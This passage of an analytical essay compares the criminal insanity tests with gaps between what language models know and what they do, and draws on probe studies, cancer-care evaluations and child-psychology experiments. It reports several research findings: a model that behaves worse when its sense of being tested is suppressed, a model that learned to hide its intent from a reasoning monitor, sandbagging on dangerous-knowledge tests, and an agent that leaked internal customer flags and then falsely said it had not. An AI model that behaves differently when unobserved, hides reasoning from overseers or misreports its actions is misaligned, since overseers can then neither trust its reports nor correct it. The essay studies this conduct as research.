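In Texas, defendants who plead insanity have to show that they did not know their conduct was wrong. One jury convicted Andrea Yates in 2002, and another acquitted her in 2006 under the same test. The two juries may have interpreted "know" differently, but the evidence had also changed. An appeals court had ordered the second trial because an expert witness gave false testimony at the first.

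The trial judge in *Clark v. Arizona* seems to have used the narrow reading. He found that Eric Clark had paranoid schizophrenia and distorted perceptions when he shot the police officer, but convicted him because Clark knew the act was wrong. As Morse and Hoffman report, Clark had told classmates a few weeks earlier that he wanted to shoot police officers, so the judge may also have doubted that delusions explained the killing.

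The Australian judge Owen Dixon gave the jury the broad reading in *R v Porter* (1933), the trial of a man who had poisoned his infant son. Dixon said a man might not know his act was wrong if a disordered mind left him unable to reason about it with a moderate degree of sense and composure. The jury found Porter not guilty on the ground of insanity. Under this instruction, a defendant who can say that killing is a crime may still have an excuse.

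Whether a defendant's excuse is cognitive or volitional can depend on the choice of reading. Yates has a cognitive excuse only on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, her lawyers would have to argue from the same state of mind that she could not obey the law because she felt an absolute duty to save her children. The Model Penal Code would allow either argument, but Texas has no volitional prong, so her defence there depended on the broad reading. Morse and Hoffman think the volitional argument misdescribes her anyway, since she carried out her intention competently and the fault was in her beliefs.

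Morse and Hoffman point out that replacing "know" with "appreciate" may signal a broader test without indicating how much broader, or in what way. A court could reach the same result under either word by reading "know" broadly or "appreciate" narrowly.

The broad reading also needs a limit. Otherwise, a person would count as knowing a rule only if they obeyed it, as the boldest defence of the cognitive view held. A more workable version requires only that the knowledge have some influence on what the person does. A shoplifter who checks for cameras before she takes a coat passes this test, because her knowledge that theft is forbidden affects how she steals.

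### Information that a model contains, uses or can report

Courts can usually assume that a person who is aware of a fact can both mention it and act on it. That assumption is less safe for a language model. The philosopher Eno Agolli distinguishes three relations that an AI system can have to a piece of information. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, defines them roughly as follows:

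- The system contains the information if someone who examined its internal states could in principle recover it.
- The system uses the information if it affects which conclusions the system reaches and which it keeps when challenged.
- The information is available to the system's self-assessment if it affects the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified.

Agolli writes about information on whether an agent's own reasoning was sound, not about legal rules or insanity, but the distinction carries over easily to the shop's assistant. The fact that a draft email includes a home address may be recoverable from the assistant's activations, may affect what it sends, and may affect its answer when someone asks it to check the draft, but none of these guarantees the others.

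The narrow reading of "know" is closest to availability, because a defendant's own words are often the best evidence of what he was aware of. The broad reading is closest to use. Merely containing information satisfies neither reading. If a man has forgotten a promise, nobody would say he broke it knowingly, even though his memory may still hold it. In the Potemkin study, models that defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it knew the concept on the narrow reading but arguably not on the broad one.

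Agolli cites evidence that the three do not always occur together. In one experiment by Orgad and colleagues, a probe distinguished a model's correct answers from its errors better than the model did when asked whether its answer was true. Kumaran and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigned to the words of its answer predicted whether it would abandon the answer after contrary advice, which suggests that the model used this information. Yet Wang and colleagues found that the confidence that models expressed in words did not guide when they abstained. These experiments used different models and tasks, and Agolli concedes that nobody has shown all the features he describes in a single current system.

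His distinction helps explain why the triangle problem supports the volitional view so well. Claude Opus 4.6 could report that the area was 24, and it used that result when it checked its working and called 48 a mistake. Only its final answer did not follow from that result. So the model seems to have known the area on both readings, unless it also believed the area was 48.

The agent that sent a customer her risk flags is harder to classify. It had written that the flags must stay internal, so it knew the rule on the narrow reading. The only thing it did later that might reflect the rule was falsely report that it had not revealed them. If that report was concealment, the rule influenced the agent's conduct much as the shoplifter's knowledge influences hers. If it was another error, the rule may have had no influence, in which case the agent did not know it on the broad reading.

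### Why forcing agreement can make a system worse

Agolli argues that when a model says one thing and does another, training the two to agree can make the model worse. In his example, an agent reads the source code of a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error, and this time the warning is mistaken. The agent accepts the warning when it assesses its own reasoning, yet keeps its conclusion. Philosophers call this state epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

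One remedy is a veto, under which the agent drops every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. This is the best policy for an agent that cannot tell good warnings from bad ones, because most warnings are right. But the process that keeps or drops conclusions may have a useful signal that the self-assessment lacks.

Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 conclusions that each received a warning, 900 reached by bad reasoning and 100 by sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a bad one loses one, and dropping either scores nothing. The signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the bad ones. The self-assessment does not have access to this signal but includes a different check.

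| What the agent keeps | Sound | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Conclusions with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Conclusions with the signal that the self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The veto lowers the score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. The veto changes the outcome only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them, so a self-assessment can be reliable overall but unreliable in the cases where it changes the outcome.

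The figures are invented, and the result requires a very good signal. If the signal were present in 90% of the sound cases and 10% of the bad ones, an agent that followed it would keep 90 sound cases and 90 bad ones and score zero, the same as if it dropped everything.

Agolli's more general point, which does not depend on these numbers, is that a developer cannot tell which side to correct just from an agent's disagreement with itself. He describes an auditing agent that concludes a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. The agent should drop its conclusion here and keep it in the software example, even though the conflict looks the same in both. A training scheme that rewards agreement may teach the self-assessment to approve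 whatever the agent concludes.

This danger seems just as real for a model that states a rule and breaks it. Suppose a developer penalised the refund agent whenever its actions contradicted its notes. The agent might learn to withhold the flags, but it might instead learn to send them without first noting that they were internal. The customer would be no better off, and the transcript would now make it look as if the agent didn't know the rule, so the failure would fall under the cognitive prong instead of the volitional one. Agolli cites a related experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning eventually learned to hide its intent from the monitor.

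Agolli would treat the agent's negative self-assessment as a reason to check its conclusion. He would require the agent to drop the conclusion only if there were evidence that doing so improved results in the disputed cases. In the shop, checking could mean holding an email until a filter or staff member had reviewed it.

### A probe that found hazards the model missed

*Interpretability without actionability* makes one of the strongest claims that a model knows more than it acts on. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case notes, of which physicians had judged 144 to contain a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The prompt asked the model to identify any hazard that required action and recommend what to do. It caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). A probe trained on the model's activations had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve)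 of 98.2%, meaning that it would score a random hazardous case higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

*Interpretability without actionability* subtracts the detection rate from the AUROC and calls the result a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. The subtraction is a mistake because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while a detection rate also depends on the score threshold for flagging a case. A model that ranked every case perfectly could still detect only 45% of hazards if its threshold were very high, and a model that called every message hazardous would detect 100% without showing any understanding.

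Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. At its best layer, the probe classified about 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while the model answered 281 correctly, or 70%. Calling every case harmless would have been correct 64% of the time.

It is also possible to work out how many hazards the probe must have detected at the model's own rate of false alarms. Let f be the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and s the share of hazards detected at that setting. A stricter setting cannot detect more than s, and a looser one cannot detect more than all of them, so

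> AUROC ≤ f × s + (1 − f)

Qwen raised false alarms in 40 of the 256 harmless cases, so f is about 0.156. With an AUROC of 0.982, s must be at least 0.88, which means the probe would catch at least 88% of the hazards with no more false alarms than the model. The real gap is therefore at least 43 points.

Much of that gap came from how the researchers scored the answers. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and so missed advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When they used a better list of phrases, the detection rate rose to 72.9%. The model had therefore caught about half of the hazards it was originally scored as missing.

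The remaining gap does not show that the model had information about hazards that it failed to act on. A probe can recover information that the model never uses, just as a linguist could identify a caller's home town from a recording of an emergency call even if the operator ignored the caller's accent. This is a serious possibility here because the probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the first of the model's 28 layers. The model has done little computation by that point, so the probe may have relied largely on the words in the message.

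The hazardous and harmless cases also came mostly from different sources. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was written for the study would classify 80% of the cases correctly without recognising any hazards. The actual probe did better, but some of its success may have come from differences in style.

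### Attempts to correct the missed hazards

If a model is using information about hazards, changing the relevant activations should change its answers. The researchers tried four ways of doing this. One used a second model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through more than 33,000 named medical concepts that researchers can adjust by hand. The other three changed Qwen's activations directly. The table gives the most successful setting for each method, judged by the hazards corrected against the correct detections lost. (For the concepts, it covers only the cases that the physician wrote for the study.)

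| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts linked to hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Twenty internal features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activations at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Activations at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the named concepts did more harm than good. Switching off randomly chosen concepts corrected more of the missed hazards, 26 of 85, but also made the model miss 29 hazards it had previously detected. The corrections therefore probably came from disturbing the model rather than from restoring any knowledge of hazards. Amplifying the 20 features changed no classifications.

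For the last two methods, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the hazards it caught and over those it missed, then added the difference between the two averages while the model answered. At ordinary strength, both methods lost as many correct detections as they gained. At the highest strength, the layer 23 method corrected about a quarter of the missed hazards and lost few correct detections. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random change of the same strength, but at half that strength a random change lost more detections than it gained.

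These results are weak evidence about what information the model uses. A method may fail because the model doesn't use the information to answer, or because the method is too crude. Success would also be ambiguous, because the added difference came from comparing caught hazards with missed ones and was only partly aligned with the difference between hazardous and harmless cases.

The study is therefore better evidence for the cognitive view than for the volitional one. On the narrow reading, the model's answer was the only evidence of what it knew, and in the cases it missed, that answer showed no awareness of a hazard. On the broad reading, nobody has shown that information about the hazard influenced anything the model did. The claim that the model knew but failed to act requires a third standard, under which containing information is enough to count as knowing. Criminal courts do not apply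 that standard to people.

### The right treatment in the reasoning but not in the decision

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing knowledge in models' written reasoning instead of their activations. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, they tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 2,005 cancer care decisions, most of which came from American treatment guidelines. A conventional program compared each answer with the correct one and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step.

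In 3.1% to 9.1% of the items, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the right step but the program did not mark the decision correct. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure of decision rather than a gap in knowledge. It happened most often in two situations. When guidelines allowed several treatments, models listed the right one and then asked for more information. When the choice depended on several biological markers, they identified the most important marker but recommended several treatments side by side.

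On the narrow reading, these models knew at least that the right treatment was an option. On the broad reading, a model must also understand why that treatment suits this patient, which a list of options does not show. A medical student who writes down every drug she remembers will usually include the right one. The study counts models' lists of options together with cases in which a model clearly identifies the right treatment but recommends another. Only cases of the second kind would show that the model knew the answer on both readings.

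Even those cases might not resemble a loss of control. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gaps in cautious models, such as Qwen 3.6-Plus, that often declined to choose, which is closer to indecision than to working out 24 and then writing 48.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, but also the lowest score on the guideline questions, answering 15.8% correctly compared with 23.0% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one, so its decisions fell short of its reasoning less often. This illustrates Agolli's warning that greater internal consistency can accompany worse performance.

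Zhang and colleagues suggest closing the gap by rewarding models for recognising when not to commit. That might restrain a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it seems the wrong remedy for Qwen 3.6-Plus, which had the largest gap because it already held back too often.

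## Children and adults who can state a rule and do not follow it

Psychologists debated gaps between knowledge and action long before anyone found one in a language model. Young children, patients with frontal lobe damage and people with psychopathy can all state rules and then break them. For each group, researchers disagree about whether the cause is a lack of knowledge or a lack of control.

### Three-year-olds and the shape game

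The best-studied example is a card game for preschool children. The experimenter sets out two trays, one marked with a blue rabbit and the other with a red boat. The child sorts cards that show red rabbits and blue boats, so every card matches one tray by colour and the other by shape. The child first plays the colour game, in which a red rabbit goes with the red boat. After a few cards, the experimenter announces the shape game, in which rabbits go with the rabbit and boats with the boat.

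Three-year-olds do well at whichever game comes first. After the switch, most keep sorting by the old rule, even though the experimenter repeats the new one before every card. *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) describes an early study in which 65% of three- to four-year-olds failed after the switch and 75% of five-year-olds passed. 89% of the time, a child got all five cards right or all five wrong.

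Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) interrupted children who were still sorting by the old rule, colour, and asked them where the rabbits and the boats went in the shape game. Almost all of them pointed to the correct trays. When they were then told to play the shape game, nearly all of them sorted the next card by colour. They made this mistake even if they had sorted only one card in the first game, which is hardly enough to form a habit. They also made it when they had to keep their hands still and say aloud where the card went.

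The simplest inhibition explanation is that the child knows what to do and means to do it, but cannot hold back a response she has already learned. That would be a small-scale version of the loss of control in the volitional prong. Jacques, Zelazo and colleagues (1999) tested this explanation by having children watch a puppet sort cards, so that they had no response of their own to hold back. The children said the puppet was right when it kept to the old rule and wrong when it switched correctly. So the child thinks the card belongs where she puts it, and her mistake is not a failure of control.

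Zelazo and Frye had a different explanation, based on how children represent rules. A three-year-old can hold "red here, blue there" in mind, and she can hold "rabbits here, boats there", but she cannot yet put both pairs under a higher rule for which pair applies in which game. Without that higher rule, she sorts by whichever pair the situation brings to mind. Zelazo and colleagues found that children of this age could sort by four rules at once as long as no two rules conflicted over the same card, so the number of rules isn't the problem.

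In *Helping children apply their knowledge to their behavior on a dimension-switching task*, Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003) kept the idea of inhibition but applied it to attention instead of movement. They argue that once a child has been thinking of a card as a red thing, her attention sticks to its colour, which they call "attentional inertia". In their standard game, 42% of three-year-olds and 92% of four-year-olds switched successfully. When the experimenter asked the child to say what each card was ("a truck") before sorting it, 78% of the three-year-olds switched. The four-year-olds' success rate fell to 57% when the cards they had already sorted lay face up in the trays, leaving the old pattern visible.

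The theory of higher rules does not easily explain why labelling helps, since saying "truck" does not teach a child how two pairs of rules fit together. Kirkham and colleagues also point out that adults, who understand higher rules, respond more slowly just after a switch. But attentional inertia does not easily explain another result. In one version of the game, Zelazo and colleagues replaced the old colours at the switch and kept the old shapes, so children who had sorted red rabbits and blue boats by colour now had to sort green rabbits and yellow boats by shape. Nothing red or blue remained to hold their attention, yet this version was as hard as the standard one. When both the colours and the shapes were new, children usually succeeded. The researchers infer that using the colour rules had suppressed the shape rules, as well as leaving the colour rules active.

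If the attentional inertia account is right, the cognitive and volitional prongs become hard to distinguish. The child's inability to control her attention sounds volitional, but it causes her to misjudge where the card should go, which sounds cognitive.

### Making the question as hard as the card

Munakata and Yerys (2001) noticed that the question used to check whether children knew the rule was easier than the sorting task. "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" mentions only shape, while the card shows a truck that is also red. Kirkham and colleagues observe that a child could even answer without remembering the rule, because only one of the trays has a truck on it. When Munakata and Yerys instead asked where the *red trucks* went in the shape game, children often got the question wrong too, and the gap between what they said and what they did largely disappeared.

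This removes the main evidence that the children fully knew the new rule but did not follow it. But it does not show that they lacked knowledge and had perfect control, because the word "red" may capture a child's attention just as a red card does.

Blackwell, Cepeda and Munakata (2009), in *When simple things are meaningful*, defend a third explanation, that the child remembers the new rule too weakly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her memory of it has a strength of 5. The easy question needs a strength of only 2, since nothing competes with the answer. Sorting a red truck needs 7, because the rule has to override her tendency to sort by colour. She will answer the question correctly and sort the card wrongly, although neither her knowledge nor her self-control changed in between. An older child with a strength of 8 will get both right, and should also answer the easy question faster.

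To check that prediction, Blackwell and colleagues tested 42 five- and six-year-olds on a harder game with three sorting rules. Only 12 of them switched rules. Those 12 answered easy questions about the rules in about 1.2 seconds, while the rest took 1.7 seconds. They were also faster at matching stripes to stripes and dots to dots, a game with nothing to inhibit, even after the researchers allowed for age and general speed. But they were no quicker to learn which of two rocks usually hid an animal, so they do not seem to have been simply brighter or keener. The evidence is only suggestive because one group had just 12 children. If the finding is right, a child can know a rule well enough to report it but too weakly for it to govern what she does, which is close to the difference between knowing that an act is wrong and appreciating that it is wrong.

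A gap between stating a rule and following it is evidence of lost control only if the tests of each are equally demanding. Otherwise, someone with moderate knowledge of the rule may know enough to pass the first test but too little to pass the second.

Some psychologists still think there are real gaps between knowing a rule and following it. Infants of about eight months who watch an experimenter hide a toy in a new place often reach for the old hiding place, and occasionally they look at the new one while they reach. *Looking closely at infants*, a commentary on a rival theory of this error, argues that both infants and adults can act against their intentions. However, looking may require a weaker memory of where the toy is than reaching does.

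### Goal neglect and patient EVR

Adults with frontal-lobe damage make similar errors in a harder card game, where they must work out the rule from the experimenter's feedback. After the rule changes, they often keep following the old one, and some can state the new rule while doing so. Patients can become visibly agitated during these errors, and Kirkham and colleagues had the informal impression that some of their three-year-olds did too. Agitation suggests that a person partly recognises the mistake, which is unexpected given the puppet experiment.

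Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, studied what they call goal neglect, in which a person disregards a requirement despite understanding and remembering it. In their main task, pairs of letters and numbers flashed side by side, and participants read aloud the letters on one side only. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign indicated which side to read from then on. Some participants ignored the sign trial after trial, although they could explain afterwards what it meant.

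Goal neglect was extremely common after frontal damage, but it also occurred in healthy people, especially those with low scores on tests of general intelligence. It was more likely when the task was new, when people got little feedback on their errors and when several requirements applied at once. In a later review, Duncan connects it with the difficulty of breaking a complicated task into parts that one can attend to separately. An inability to resist an urge seems an unlikely cause, since people have no urge to ignore a plus sign. Following the rule was also harder than stating it, because participants could explain the sign at leisure but had to use it while reading a stream of letters.

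Duncan and colleagues write that the requirement seems to slip the person's mind, which is roughly what Clarke said about the groceries in her bag. A patient with a frontal lesion could cite a disease, but he would still have to prove a defect of reason.

The patient known as EVR had a more general problem. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible until the age of 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. He then went bankrupt through disastrous business ventures and divorced twice. Eslinger and Damasio (1985) found that his intelligence was still above average. Saver and Damasio (1991) later gave him written and spoken problems about social situations, and he was at least as good as healthy people at thinking of possible responses and predicting their consequences.

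Damasio thought that EVR had lost a kind of bodily warning. Most people who have suffered from a bad decision feel uneasy when they are about to repeat it. Damasio called this feeling a somatic marker and thought that it steers them away. In his group's gambling game, players draw from four packs of cards, two of which pay well at first but lose money overall. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad pack, and then avoid it. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such reaction and kept choosing the bad packs. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) reported that three of their six patients did so even after working out which packs were bad.

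Those three patients are better evidence of a real gap than the children are, because naming a bad pack and avoiding it require much the same information. But they were playing with toy money, so they may not have cared enough to stop choosing the bad packs. Fellows and Farah (2005) also found a more ordinary cause for the poor results. The bad packs look best at first in the original game, and when they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played normally. These patients seem able to learn which packs are bad but have trouble abandoning a preference once formed, much as three-year-olds have trouble abandoning the colour game.

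There is also some doubt about whether such patients' social knowledge is intact. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex (2005)* compared 20 of them with nine patients who had damage higher up in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial patients were worse than the volunteers at reading emotion from nonverbal expressions. A man with this difficulty might know that he should stop teasing a colleague who is upset, but fail to see that she is upset. Saver and Damasio's problems would not reveal this difficulty, because they describe in words what he would have to notice for himself in a real office.

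### Psychopathy

Researchers once called the effects of ventromedial damage "pseudopsychopathy". Schneider and Koenigs summarise psychopathy as shallow emotions, a callous lack of empathy, impulsivity and irresponsibility. People with psychopathy can usually say which acts are wrong, but saying so seems to have little effect on them.

Some philosophers and lawyers think that psychopaths who can state moral rules don't really understand what they are saying. The main evidence comes from a test of whether people distinguish moral rules, such as the one against hitting people, from conventions, such as the one against talking in class. Most children know that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would not. Blair (1995) gave the test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals. The psychopaths failed to draw the distinction, and they seldom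 mentioned the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong. Oddly, their error was to treat conventions as moral rules. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to impress the staff with their respect for rules.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) designed a version of the test in which prisoners could not score well by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners in advance that half of the acts on the list were moral wrongs. A prisoner's overall level of psychopathy did not predict his score, though some individual traits did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Their test may be too easy to settle the question, since a person can learn which acts other people call immoral without understanding why anyone objects.

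Morse, who wants a rationality test to replace the volitional prong, would excuse some of these offenders. In *Psychopathy and Criminal Responsibility* (2008), he argues that a severe psychopath cannot grasp or be guided by moral concern for others, and so lacks the best reason for not hurting people. Maibom (2008), in *The Mad, the Bad, and the Psychopath*, replies that psychopaths' ability to understand morality is reduced but not lost. The disagreement depends on how "appreciate" is defined. Most psychopaths appreciate what they do if that means only understanding that an act harms someone and that others condemn it for that reason. Many do not if the harm must matter to them, but that standard would also excuse many callous people who have no disorder.

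Courts have generally been unsympathetic to offenders who can state a rule and do not follow it. The drafters of the Model Penal Code had such offenders in mind when they excluded abnormalities shown only by repeated criminal or antisocial conduct from the definition of mental disease. Where the law was less explicit, the outcome depended heavily on how psychiatrists classified the defendant's condition. The Durham rule in Washington, D.C., required a mental disease, and psychiatrists at the city's main public mental hospital used to testify that a "sociopathic personality" was not one. They reversed that position over a weekend in 1957, and as a result Comer Blocker, whom a jury had recently convicted of murder, obtained a new trial.

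In *R v Byrne* (1960), an English court treated a psychopath's failing as a loss of control. Doctors testified that Byrne, who had strangled a young woman, was a sexual psychopath who found his violent desires difficult or impossible to resist. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced his conviction from murder to manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility but left his life sentence in place. Byrne's difficulty was an excess of desire, whereas Morse describes indifference in people who would receive the same diagnosis.

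### From children to language models

Equally demanding tests of a language model would use the same conversation, details and room for reasoning. For instance, at the point where the shop's assistant would otherwise send a draft, it would have to say whether that draft broke the address rule. By this standard, the greedy-agents study does not prove a failure of control, because computing the right values was a less demanding test than pressing the right button.

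The comparison with people supports this choice of test but provides little evidence about causes. Kirkham and colleagues had reason to link three-year-olds with frontal patients, since the prefrontal cortex is immature in the children and damaged in the patients. Language models have no prefrontal cortex, so a model that keeps following an old rule may have an unrelated problem. A child also speaks and sorts with different muscles, so it made sense to suspect her hand and use a puppet to check. That explanation doesn't fit a model, which states a rule and breaks it by the same process.

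A model's circumstances also differ from a child's. Its earlier output normally stays in its input, which is like always having the cards face up in the card game. Most children master the shape game by age five without any training in it, but a model does not outgrow its errors this way.

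## Telling "could not" from "did not"

Equally demanding tests can show that someone knew a rule when she broke it, but not whether she could have followed it. Both prongs of the insanity tests excuse only people who could not have followed the rule. For about two decades, American federal courts asked juries to decide whether a defendant could have followed the law, until one of those courts decided in 1984 that nobody could answer that question.

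### The end of the volitional prong in Lyons

Robert Lyons developed several painful illnesses in 1978. His doctors prescribed narcotics, he became addicted, and prosecutors eventually charged him with twelve counts of obtaining drugs by fraud. He wanted to argue that the addiction had damaged his brain and left him without substantial capacity to conform to the law. The trial judge would not let the jury hear evidence of the addiction.

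In *United States v. Lyons*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that addiction alone is not a mental disease, though brain damage caused by drugs might be. It then took up an issue that neither side had raised at trial and abolished the volitional prong in its courts. The majority opinion by Gee (1984) relied heavily on psychiatrists' doubts about their own evidence.

The American Psychiatric Association (1983) had set out those doubts in a statement of December 1982, six months after the Hinckley verdict. It wanted courts to keep the insanity defence, which it considered essential to the moral integrity of the criminal law. But it wrote that the boundary between impulses people cannot resist and impulses they merely fail to resist is "probably no sharper than between twilight and dusk", a sentence that Gee quoted.

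Richard Bonnie, a law professor, had made a similar argument in the American Bar Association's journal in 1983. Gee quotes Bonnie as saying that there is no objective way to separate offenders who were "undeterrable" from those who were "merely undeterred", or a substantial loss of self-control from a smaller one. Bonnie thought that fabricated symptoms and "moral mistakes" were most likely when experts and jurors had to speculate about whether a defendant could have resisted.

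Gee also argued that most psychotic defendants who fail a volitional test would fail a cognitive one too, so the volitional test was unnecessary for them. In addition, prosecutors had to prove sanity beyond reasonable doubt, and he thought it almost impossible to prove that an impulse was resistible. He concluded that courts should treat every criminal impulse as resistible until science improved. Six months later, Congress dropped the volitional prong for all federal courts in the 1984 Act.

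Bonnie's argument about measurement is more serious than the other two. The problem of proof was a reason to move the burden to the defendant, which Congress also did, but it wasn't a reason to change the test. The claim about overlap fits badly with the rest of the opinion, because if nobody can measure self-control, it is hard to see how anyone knows which patients lack it.

Dissenting in *United States v. Lyons*, Rubin (1984) replied that a lack of good expert evidence does not remove the need to decide whether a defendant was to blame. Juries regularly decide on mental states that nobody can observe, such as whether a threat coerced someone. He also pointed out that the majority had no data showing the volitional test worked badly. In Wyoming, people had guessed that between 13% and 57% of criminal defendants pleaded insanity. The true figure was about one in 200, and only one of the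 102 insanity pleas succeeded.

These figures rebut the fear that insanity pleas set criminals free, but they do not rebut Bonnie's argument. Juries could reject nearly every plea and still have no reliable way of picking the few that deserve to succeed. Rubin's better point was that the new rule was meant to avoid moral mistakes, yet some people who could not have obeyed the law would certainly be convicted under it.

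Neither judge in *Lyons* denied that such people might exist. They disagreed about whether anyone could identify them. The American Psychiatric Association now holds, in its *Position Statement on the Insanity Defense* (2019, first approved in 2007), that serious mental disorders can substantially impair a person's capacity "to inhibit behavior that violates the law".

### The policeman at the elbow

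Lawyers have sometimes tried to identify irresistible impulses by asking whether the defendant would have acted with a policeman at his elbow. If he would have held back, the impulse was resistible and he has no excuse. Otherwise, he could not control himself. The gallows that Garvey imagined for M'Naghten is a harsher version of the same test.

The test can wrongly deny an excuse, because a person may be able to hold back briefly in front of a policeman but not for long without one. Many people with Tourette syndrome can suppress their tics for a few minutes in a doctor's office, but not all day. The policeman also changes more than the risk of arrest. He might startle the defendant out of a delusion or remind him that the act is a crime, so the defendant's restraint would not show which change caused it.

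The test can also wrongly excuse people who do not mind being caught. John Hinckley fired at President Reagan in front of police officers and Secret Service agents. He was trying to impress a film actress, so witnesses suited his purpose. His indifference to arrest may have been a sign of a disordered mind, but it does not show that he was unable to stop himself from shooting.

Nobody can check what a defendant would have done with a policeman present, since the crime happened once and without one. This problem is largely absent with language models, because a developer can give the same version of a model the same conversation, with one sentence added, a hundred times. Bonnie's argument is therefore weaker against tests of models than against tests of people.

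But an added sentence, like the policeman, may change several things at once. It may give the model a stronger reason to comply, and it may also make the rule clearer or draw attention to a fact the model had overlooked. A careful experiment would compare it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

### Models that suspect a test

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of the policeman is a sign that someone is testing it. If a model followed a rule whenever its input suggested a test and broke it otherwise, that would be good evidence that it could have followed the rule in the other cases too.

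Anthropic tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6 by weakening the model's internal representation of being tested. The researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and one describing an AI having an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that roughly represents being tested. The researchers then suppressed that direction while the model worked, about as strongly as they could without producing strange output. As a control, they suppressed directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

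They tried four directions related to testing, and only the one just described had a substantial effect. Suppressing it caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations, mainly cooperation with harmful requests from users and harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. The model then misbehaved more often than the previous model, Opus 4.5, ordinarily does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every condition.

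Opus 4.6 may refuse some harmful requests only because it suspects that someone is watching. Anthropic accepts that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than its tests suggest. But Anthropic also offers the explanation that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse. If so, suppressing the suspicion made the model worse at recognising what the user was trying to do, which would be a cognitive failure even though the experiment looks like a test of motivation.

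The results near zero are also hard to interpret because the suspicion never fully disappeared. The researchers used an activation oracle to describe the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each blackmail transcript, and counted the model as aware of the test if even one description mentioned it. The rate was very high at first and remained fairly high after they suppressed the direction. But this standard is lenient. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 5% of tokens, independently, about 92% of transcripts would count as aware. Opus 4.6 may have had less suspicion than these rates imply, but nobody has shown that it had none.

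The same method can help detect a model that hides an ability. A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge, or may be withholding it because it recognises the test. Suppressing the directions for test awareness and refusal had no significant effect on Opus 4.6's scores on two sets of biology questions. This is some evidence that its wrong answers there were real errors.

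A model that broke a rule equally often whether or not it suspected a test might still be able to comply. Like Hinckley, it might have no tendency to avoid being caught.

### A perfect record of violations

A model that breaks a rule every time may still be able to follow it. Similarly, a burglar with forty convictions may be unable to stop, or he may choose not to. A forty-first conviction makes it more likely that he will do it again, but it fits both explanations equally well. Using the convictions alone to prove incapacity would be circular, and the Model Penal Code rules it out by excluding abnormalities shown only by repeated misconduct.

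Shin's file-reading experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4 kept agreeing to open files one at a time and then did not, shows how misleading a perfect record can be. Shin tested six models in ten sessions each under the default wording, and all of them had a compliance rate of 0%. Ten failures are a small sample to begin with. If a model complies with probability p, and its sessions are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

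> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is about 26% for ten sessions and about 5% for sixty. More sessions would lower it further, but only for the same wording. No number of sessions would show what the model would do if something changed.

In all 30 sessions with the default wording, the model complied after a single correction. In another experiment, Shin removed the tools that let agents process many files at once, and average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini went from 0% to 100%, so they clearly could open files one by one.

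However, removing a shortcut does not test whether a model can resist it. A man who stays sober on a ship with no alcohol has shown that he can live without drink, but he might still be unable to walk past a bar. The correction is better evidence of control. Llama 3.3 70B reached only 24% even without the shortcut, so it may have lacked part of the skill.

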